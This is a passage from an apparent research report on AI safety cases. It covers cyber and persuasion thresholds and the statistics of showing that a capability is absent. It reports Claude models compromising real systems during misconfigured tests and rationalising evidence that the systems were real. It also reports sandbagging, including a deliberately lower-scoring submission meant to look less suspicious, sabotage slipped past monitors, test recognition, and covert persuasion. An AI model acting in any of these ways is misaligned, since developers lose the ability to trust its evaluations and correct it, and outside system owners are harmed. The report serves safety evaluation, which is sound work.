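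Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest risk models, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This assumes that AI and people find the same things easy. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail at the "easiest" attack but still be capable of one that experts consider advanced.

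The five parts cover only conventional attacks. A developer can't test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so even in 2024 the case relied on monitoring and emergency shutdown for novel attacks, rather than on inability. Goemans and colleagues warn that the harm might come faster than the response, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

### Why the argument no longer works for leading models

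The template's worked example would fail today at the fourth part. Goemans and colleagues suggested using challenges from Cybench, a public collection. By June 2026 Anthropic had stopped running Cybench because its models scored too high for the results to be informative, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tests for the same reason.

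Results on harder challenges are similar. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

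These scores do not prove that a non-expert with the model could attack a power grid, since each challenge tests a few skills in isolation. But the inability case requires the model to fail these challenges, and it does not. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced the template, anticipated this. It said that confidence in the argument should fall as results approached the threshold, and that more capable systems would need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. The template could still work for a much weaker model.

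### Helping an attacker and attacking alone

Goemans and colleagues measured how much a model helps a person. They suggested that later work might cover AI systems that attack on their own, but called such capabilities "speculative at this stage". The ability to attack without a person matters more for takeover than the ability to help one.

A person who gets help from a model still chooses the target, supplies money and accounts, notices when something goes wrong and decides what to do next. A model working alone has to do all of that itself. As with other kinds of misuse, the ability to help people is therefore weak evidence that a model could run a whole operation. The reverse inference is much stronger, because a model that can run a whole operation can usually do parts of one for somebody else.

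The companies draw their lines in different places:

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Who runs the operation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | a person or the model |
| OpenAI, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | the model |
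| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | a person |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | give meaningful technical help using known methods | a person, at least for large operations |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | conduct entire operations, develop new methods and adapt in order to keep its access | the model |

OpenAI's High level can already include a model that carries out cyberattacks without human help. The Critical level differs mainly in how well defended the targets are, how many of them the model can break into, and whether the methods are new.

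Google has only one cyber level, defined by the help a model gives. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the level and may raise the threshold if the model still seems far away. Google recommends weaker protection against theft for models at this level than for those that automate AI research, partly because defenders could use automation too.

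Anthropic's tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, has no cyber threshold. The security writer at rud.is (2026) found it odd that, as a result, the August Risk Report has no chapter or rating for cyber, which the writer considers the biggest single reason for the changes in the report.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the UK test ranges

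Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. It attributes the restriction to a "step-change" in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws by itself. Anthropic also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The UK institute tested Mythos Preview on two ranges, which are practice networks built for attacks. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial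 equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

By May the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. Finishing the Cooling Tower range for the first time is better evidence of improvement. The newer version had the same product name, so an inability case has to specify which version of a model its tests cover.

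The same post reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who made a similar comparison on other tests and thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. The comparison weakens the idea that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but it also means two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other. A restricted release is evidence of how a company judged the risk, but it is a poor measure of the model's ability.

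The ranges are easier to attack than most well-run networks. The attacker starts inside, nobody responds to the attack, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A model that fails can try again, whereas on a defended network the first failure might alert somebody and end the attack. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

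The institute also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute limited how much text the models could process on each task, because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. These tests are now too easy to establish an upper bound on what a leading model can do.

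### Mythos 5 in the lower tier

In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although it was the strongest model at cyber tasks that the company had tested. A gap between the tier definitions helps explain this. A Tier 1 model depends on people to complete *large-scale* operations, while a Tier 2 model needs no people and develops new methods. A model that can capture a small network alone with known methods fits neither description well. This gap matters for takeover because a system might start with small operations and grow.

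Anthropic released the model in two forms. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but additional safeguards. An automated probe screens everything Fable 5 processes and passes suspicious cases to a second model, which decides whether to block them. When a case is blocked, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Because the safeguards triggered consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, the company concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

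This is a reasonable claim about customers, but it is not an inability argument, because the skill is still in the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could use all of it, and so could a copy of the model running inside Anthropic without the safeguards.

### Astra in the higher one

OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. It also gave a High rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between those two models.

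Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. The company then built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

More persuasive evidence came from laboratory trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents. It built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to try again on that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also defeated the protections of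 a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and succeeded in 59% of attempts at long operations, up from 27% for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

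OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory and none against Irregular's best-defended targets do not obviously count as "many", so the rating required some judgement. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which was sensible because it regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a developer claiming inability needs an upper bound.

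A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself, but needs a person to plan the wider campaign, could meet OpenAI's Critical definition and still be in Anthropic's Tier 1. The labels alone therefore don't show that Astra is far more dangerous than Mythos 5.

### Real break-ins during misconfigured tests

The four break-ins by Claude models are evidence from outside the laboratory. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic counted seven test runs across the four incidents, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and gained access to a security company's live database.

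Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the first three incidents required only basic techniques. Public tests concentrate on how well models do against hardened targets, but many real systems are much easier to break into. Even if a developer shows that a model cannot break into a well-protected bank, the model may still be able to break into useful systems that are less secure.

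Mythos 5 also found ways around obstacles. When it could not pay for something it needed to register an account, it found a free service it could use instead. A safety case that assumed this step required money would have been wrong.

However, the incidents are weak evidence that these models could take over. Each involved one copy of a model working on an exercise that told it to attack something. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide. None of the models tried to hold on to power or defeat people trying to remove them. The models may have had no reason to hide, so the lack of an attempt does not prove that they were unable to.

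In July, Anthropic thought the models had gone so far because they simply believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought they had explained away evidence to the contrary and pursued the task recklessly. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, reports one comparison behind this change. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time, they recognised 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had treated only 1% that way in its reasoning.

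This matters for safety cases that rely on a model's good intentions, since a model can do real harm without a hostile goal. In re-creations of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. But Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

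### What can still close a route

A developer of a leading model can no longer include cyber skill in its blocking set. For each route that a lack of cyber skill used to close, the developer must now show that the model lacks another prerequisite. Seizing digital infrastructure is the only route that strictly requires hacking. To close it by inability, the developer would now have to show that the model cannot stay hidden for long enough or cannot plan operations against many targets at once.

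Cyber skill can also make up for other weaknesses. In self-replication tests, models struggled with the identity checks needed to rent computers, but a model that can break into computers may not have to rent any. When a model gets better at hacking, the developer therefore has to reconsider whether the prerequisites it seemed unable to meet are still necessary.

Better defences could raise the level of skill that a route requires. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first was an attempt to do this, and Google also expects automated defence to reduce the danger. If important systems become secure enough, a model that is good at hacking today might be unable to enter them. But the incidents involved basic weaknesses that some owners had not fixed, even though defenders already know how to fix them.

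Concealment is now the more promising prerequisite to test, although the evidence is already mixed. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and on simulated network attacks, but 52% on evasion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors when told to try, and could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of evading monitors, but Anthropic found that extra prompting or training brought it close to the older model's scores.

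Hiding from a developer's monitors is also different from hiding in other people's networks for months while their security staff search for intruders. The UK ranges had no defenders, so they could not test whether a model can hide in this second way. In May the AI Security Institute said it was adding active defences to them. If a leading model kept failing on defended ranges, even with a large budget and many attempts, its developer would have some direct evidence that it could not keep access to the systems it broke into.

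## How are thresholds for persuasion and manipulation set?

Of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only Google has a threshold for manipulation, and Google calls it exploratory. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025, then removed it from its framework. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has no persuasion category, although in one of its eight pathways a model sways government decisions.

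Chatbots can already change people's minds in experiments, so a developer can't argue that its model is unable to persuade. The developer has to say how much influence would be dangerous, but the experiments measure something quite different from what most takeover routes would require.

### Reasons, manipulation and dependence

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two ways of changing someone's mind. In *rational persuasion*, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to think them over. *Manipulation* means deliberately getting around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An AI system that wants an official to approve a new data centre could use rational persuasion by explaining the real benefits, or manipulation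 by inventing a deadline so that the official has no time to check. Threats are a separate category, coercion, because they work by restricting a person's choices.

A system can also gain influence without winning arguments, as Sotala's strategy AI does by giving good advice. An official who has followed such advice for a year may stop checking it. The system could then give one piece of bad advice on an important decision without needing to be persuasive.

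Six of the eight takeover routes can involve persuading people, but usually only a few. An escaped system could recruit an ally with an honest offer of payment, but it would probably have to lie to get a password from an employee. A system that advises a minister needs the minister to depend on it. Mass persuasion matters mainly where a system seeks power through public opinion.

### Why OpenAI dropped its category

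The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Each category had a scale that ran up to "critical".

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, it wrote that many of the challenges require solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks did not fit its criteria for tracking, emphasising severity. A manipulated election could be a disaster for a country without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A takeover would meet that definition, but OpenAI does not discuss a case where persuasion is only one step in a takeover.

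OpenAI now relies on rules instead. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also bans political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigates influence operations. Like other safeguards against misuse, these measures would not stop a misaligned model from talking an engineer into giving it more access. If OpenAI expects the model to follow the Model Spec in that situation, it is making a trustworthiness argument.

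Some persuasion remains in OpenAI's framework, whose definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Harmful manipulation also returned in OpenAI's document for regulators, but without tiers, and that document's loss-of-control tiers do not mention persuasion.

### Google's level

Google announced its Critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if the result is additional expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, kept this definition and added no Tracked level for manipulation.

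Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said Google's new category covers models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. Many models can already do that, so the definition relies on its requirements of substantial change and severe harm to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. Google does not say how large a change in belief counts as substantial.

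The level also covers only misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. Google recommends fairly modest protection against theft for a model that reaches this level, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is reasonable for propaganda but weaker for a system that officials gradually come to depend on, since people may not notice a slow change until it is hard to reverse.

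Google applied the level to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after a study of 610 people in the UK. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Google reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds, but did not say what result would have reached one. The comparison with the older model is useful for spotting a sudden improvement, but it does not show whether either model is above a dangerous level.

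xAI tests for manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dual-use capabilities that the company assesses, with cybersecurity and weapons.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. Both methods increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the person. A developer that tests only its standard model could therefore underestimate how persuasive that model would be after somebody trained it to persuade.

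The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This makes manipulation harder to distinguish from giving reasons. A reply full of factual claims looks like rational persuasion, but the reader may not have time to check which are false.

Evidence about personalised arguments is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues contrast the small effects in Hackenburg's study with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg's and Matz's teams defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither result shows how well a system could tailor its arguments to an official after months of daily conversations.

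Chatbots are not always more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The average effects were almost identical across 5,267 people and three policies.

#### DeepMind's manipulation tests

Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, extended the Gemini 3 Pro tests to 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a 0–100 scale. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while the rest read cards that were also slanted towards one side. In one version of the conversation, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they gave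 it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

On policy questions, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. Neither detectably affected whether people donated part of a small bonus ($3 in the US). The two versions were about equally effective, although the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. On health questions, however, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences.

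Counting manipulative techniques is therefore an unreliable way to measure a model's influence. The results also varied by country. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that a model with little influence on British volunteers will have little influence elsewhere.

Other research supports the finding that models can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real British petitions and told the models to conceal that they were trying to get people to sign. But signing a petition is far less risky than helping an AI system break the rules, which could end an official's career.

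#### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have one conversation about a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

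The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the result by 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about one.

Part of the reason was that there were few opportunities to bring up basic income. It came up in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who did encounter the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those whose conversations offered more openings for the subject were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems much less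 persuasive than a sustained argument.

Participants also noticed. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. They acknowledge that a determined company might persuade people more effectively, because their own study used only restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on basic income by 0.815 standard deviations in one open conversation, compared with 0.560 for DeepSeek V3.2. They also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) as evidence that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Results for one company's model are a poor guide to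 results for another's.

### One official or a million voters

The average shift in opinion is the right measure for a system that seeks power through public opinion, because a shift of one percentage point, if real, could decide a close election.

Averages are much less informative about a system that needs help from one particular kind of person. The covert campaign moved people by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Everyone might have moved by 0.05 points, or one person in twenty might have moved by a whole point and the rest not at all. A system looking for an ally could search for the susceptible person in the second case, but there would be no such person to find in the first.

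A model that can approach many officials does not need to persuade most of them, but any of them could report the attempt. Suppose the model can talk one official in a hundred into giving it access it should not have, and one in five would report the attempt. If the first report stopped all further attempts, the model's chance of success would be below 5%, however many officials it could approach. The danger depends at least as much on how readily officials report such attempts as on how persuasive the model is, so a threshold based only on the model's persuasiveness would leave out an important part of the risk.

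Dependence is even harder to test. In the eight-week experiment, the effect did not clearly grow from week to week, which is some evidence that influence does not steadily accumulate. However, the chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas an official who asks an AI system what to decide gives it a chance to persuade every time. The official also wants a full argument, and conversations of that kind moved opinions most.

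Covert persuasion would also be harder for outsiders to notice when an AI advises one minister confidentially. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could detect covert persuasion by giving a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and watching for changes in its answers. This would work for a public chatbot but would be much less useful for confidential advice, because the auditors would not have the minister's documents or know which questions to ask.

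A more direct measure of dependence would be how often officials follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong. This rate would vary with their workload and whether they had other advisers, as well as with the model. A threshold for dependence would therefore have to cover how people use a system, as Anthropic's misalignment threshold does.

Ethical limits force researchers to extrapolate even further. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot deliberately cause serious harm to participants, so they test small decisions such as whether to give up a bonus. Google's level concerns harm "at severe scale", and nobody has established how results on small decisions relate to harm at that scale.

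### The dispute over leaving persuasion out

Velez and colleagues have the best evidence for a relaxed view. A chatbot cannot make people listen to political arguments, and a company that pushed harder would risk being caught and losing customers. This evidence and OpenAI's view that persuasion needs society-wide solutions make a good case for handling election interference through usage rules, audits and monitoring after release. But that case concerns companies and campaigns that try to influence the public, whereas a misaligned system seeking help from someone who already works with it does not have to find an audience.

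In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's reasons for dropping the persuasion category "entirely unpersuasive". Thezvi thinks OpenAI treats persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem, and does not expect it to remain one. The post also suggests that a sufficiently persuasive model might be able to convince other AI systems, which matters because developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. Mythos 5 misled the monitor that accepted its reasoning about simulated targets, although it was not trying to persuade it.

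A missing persuasion threshold weakens an inability case less than critics might claim. No route strictly requires persuasion, so proof that a model was unpersuasive would not rule out any of them by itself. The missing threshold mainly weakens arguments that rely on limited affordances, such as a lack of internet access. These arguments depend on the model being unable to talk somebody into helping it, and without a threshold or a required test, the developer may never check whether it can.

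A suitable test would resemble the fake phishing emails that companies already send to their staff more than an opinion survey. The developer could have a model try to persuade employees to break an access rule during ordinary work, then count how many agree and how many report the attempt. The results would apply only to that company and its current rules, but its employees are the people a misaligned model would interact with first.

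## What would show that a capability is absent, and for how long?

To argue that a model is unable to do something, a developer needs the model to fail at it in tests, but failing a test is weaker evidence of inability than passing is of ability. A model that builds a working attack on a browser has shown that it can, but one that fails may still be capable of it if it had poor tools or too little time, or if it held back. The task may also have missed the skill that matters. A pass can mislead if the model has memorised the answer, but that error makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while errors in a failed test usually make it look safer than it is.

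### What 100 failures show

Even a perfect test leaves room for doubt. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times, independently, and never succeeds. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the model's success rate is at most about 3%. For *n* trials without a success, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

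One hundred failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%, because at those rates 100 attempts would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success. A 3% success rate is high if the model can keep trying. In 100 further attempts, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in the next 100 attempts is below 1%, evaluators would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

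The 3% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. But the bound holds only under the test's conditions. If all 100 trials used the same bad prompt, they provide little evidence of what the model could do with a good one.

### Drawing out the full ability

Elicitation is the search for the prompt, tools or extra training that will bring out a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how far the company got in eliciting those of Claude Mythos Preview. One of the main tests was SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete both an ordinary task and a secret second one without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Earlier models had almost never succeeded.

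Anthropic searched for prompts that would raise the score and found none that helped significantly. It also tested a version of the model trained to refuse fewer requests, in case refusals to do harm were lowering the score, but that version did slightly worse. Poorly worded prompts and refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the low score.

Anthropic did not train the model on the task itself. This leaves a larger gap, because extra training improved models more than better prompts did in the persuasion experiments. Anthropic's reason for not doing this training was that teaching a model to beat a monitor would probably make it better at hiding than any model the company expects to encounter in practice. It would rather train a hidden goal into a model and test whether the model reveals that goal during realistic work.

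Results can also depend heavily on the instructions. Under one set of instructions, Mythos Preview attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded on about 35% of those attempts. The same instructions lowered its success rate on a similar test, so Anthropic could not tell whether the 35% was a coincidence. An evaluator who had tried only one test or one prompt would have reached a quite different conclusion.

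Good elicitation takes time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are putting pressure on evaluators as models become harder to measure.

### Tests that miss the real ability

None of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview involved the actual steps of a sabotage pathway, such as copying out the model's weights or corrupting safety research. Every developer has this problem, because the real steps are too dangerous or too specific to rehearse, so they test models on proxy tasks instead. A model that fails a proxy task easier than the real one would probably fail the real one too, but failing a harder proxy shows very little.

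Anthropic found that a test can be harder or easier than the real situation. SHADE-Arena may be unrealistically hard because the evaluators have to put the secret task in the prompt, and the model may then reveal it by accident. A model with a hidden goal of its own would not have that difficulty. Another test was unrealistically easy because models could reason openly about a decision that they would have to conceal in practice. Models still did badly under realistic conditions, so this failure is stronger evidence of inability than a failure on SHADE-Arena. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had a similar worry when they rated its results as stronger evidence about the test tasks than about deployment.

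### Sandbagging

Mythos Preview did worse than its weaker predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on two of Anthropic's tests of covert ability. In one, evaluators gave the model a password to keep secret, and another model tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could keep the password reliably, but Opus 4.6 did best.

Anthropic thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview was sandbagging, although a lower score from a more capable model is what sandbagging would look like. In most situations it kept the secret as well as other models or slightly better. It did worse mainly against one kind of attack, which had also worked on an older model, Opus 4.5. A sandbagging model would have had to imitate that pattern. On SHADE-Arena, it would also have had to choose a score somewhat but not suspiciously better than its predecessors', without leaving any sign of this in its written reasoning.

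These arguments work against a model that deceives clumsily, and they get weaker as models improve. Anthropic also found one transcript that counts against them. In a test of AI research, Mythos Preview had several solutions with unfairly good scores and deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. One transcript does not show a general strategy. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of covert ability, but it was less confident than it had been about earlier models. OpenAI's Astra could underperform without detection when told to.

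Training records can also help show whether a model is hiding a capability. In February, Anthropic said it would probably investigate if a model's measured ability at risky tasks peaked early in fine-tuning and then slowly declined without an innocent explanation. This check could catch a model that learned to hold back partway through, but would miss one that had held back from the start.

### Models that recognise a test

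A model that can tell when it is being tested can hold back only during tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. OpenAI said in December that its newer models could often tell, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in the data or in the replies from simulated tools can give a test away.

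A model's ability to recognise tests is the biggest problem for tests of what it is inclined to do, since it can behave well for an hour more easily than it can fake a lack of skill for months. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of recognition by suppressing the patterns inside Mythos Preview associated with being tested, then repeating its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaved badly only when it believed a situation was real.

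Because models may recognise tests, Anthropic relies mainly on watching how its own staff use a new model for real work. But ordinary work seldom includes the extreme situations in which a model might misbehave. The company's August report still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### When one success is enough

How much a 3% success rate matters depends on whether the developer can undo a success. A developer cannot recall a copy of a model's weights once it has left the company, so one success may be enough. But somebody may find and remove a flaw planted in the company's code before anyone exploits it.

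If a model succeeds on 3% of its attempts, and the developer catches 30% of attempts and stops the model after the first catch, the model has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding (3/33). With 100 attempts and no risk of being stopped, its chance would be 95%. This protection depends on somebody seeing the failures and acting on them.

Anthropic expects that Mythos Preview would probably fail visibly if it tried to escape, which would give the company time to add defences. But Anthropic graded its internal monitoring as a weak mitigating factor on that pathway, two months after grading the monitoring of Opus 4.6 as moderate.

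A record without known incidents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because incidents can go undetected. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in by an early version of the model had already happened, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

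### How long a safety margin lasts

Developers can allow for some of these errors by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. For example, if models became dangerous once they could complete 40-hour cyber tasks, a developer might require new safeguards when they reach 10-hour tasks.

How long this fourfold margin lasts depends on the pace of progress, since it amounts to two doublings. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks. At that rate, the margin would have lasted 16 months. At the institute's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, it would have lasted about nine and a half months.

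The margin also has to cover the gap between assessments, which can be up to six months for Anthropic's risk reports. If a model passed the 10-hour mark just after one assessment and the next came six months later, the developer would have about three and a half months left to prepare, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for software tasks, it would have a little over one month.

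These calculations assume steady growth, but developers release models one at a time, and a single release can use up the whole margin. In OpenAI's test of breaking through defences like its own, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and its successor, Astra, on 10. If OpenAI had set a warning level at 5 and a danger level at 10, Sol would have been well below the warning level and Astra would have reached the danger level, with no model in between. Mythos Preview was a similar jump. SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic's earlier models could not find severe software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation of its August report.

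A developer can respond by testing more often, including during training. The UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. A test just before release would come too late for risks that emerge during development.

#### Forecasting the date

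Forecasts could show which thresholds need attention first, but a forecast is only as reliable as the measure it is based on. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report on the August assessment, gives scores on a test built from Anthropic's real research tasks. Model 2 scored 62.8%, about 8 points more than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's researchers scored 85%. The August assessment covers Anthropic's models up to a date roughly three months after Mythos Preview was announced. If scores kept rising at that pace, models would match the researchers about nine months after that date, in the spring of 2027.

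That date could be badly wrong even if the scores rose as predicted, because models can also cross Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged in August that this had not happened, but by November METR thought the pace of progress at the company might already have doubled.

### When Anthropic's February case would expire

A safety case can also state in advance what would make it out of date. Anthropic's pilot assessment in 2025 had a defined scope, and METR thought its conclusion would hold for other models within that scope. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and listed circumstances that would call its report into doubt without further investigation. Some were qualitative, such as evidence that a major government relied heavily on an AI system for high-stakes decisions, and others were quantitative. The table compares four of the quantitative ones with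 what is known about later models.

| Circumstance | Later models |
|---|---|
| A new model's reasoning improves by at least as much as leading models did in three months of early 2025 | Mythos Preview almost certainly met this, as did the stronger models after it |
| A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena | Mythos Preview was far below this in runs with long reasoning, at about 3.8% |
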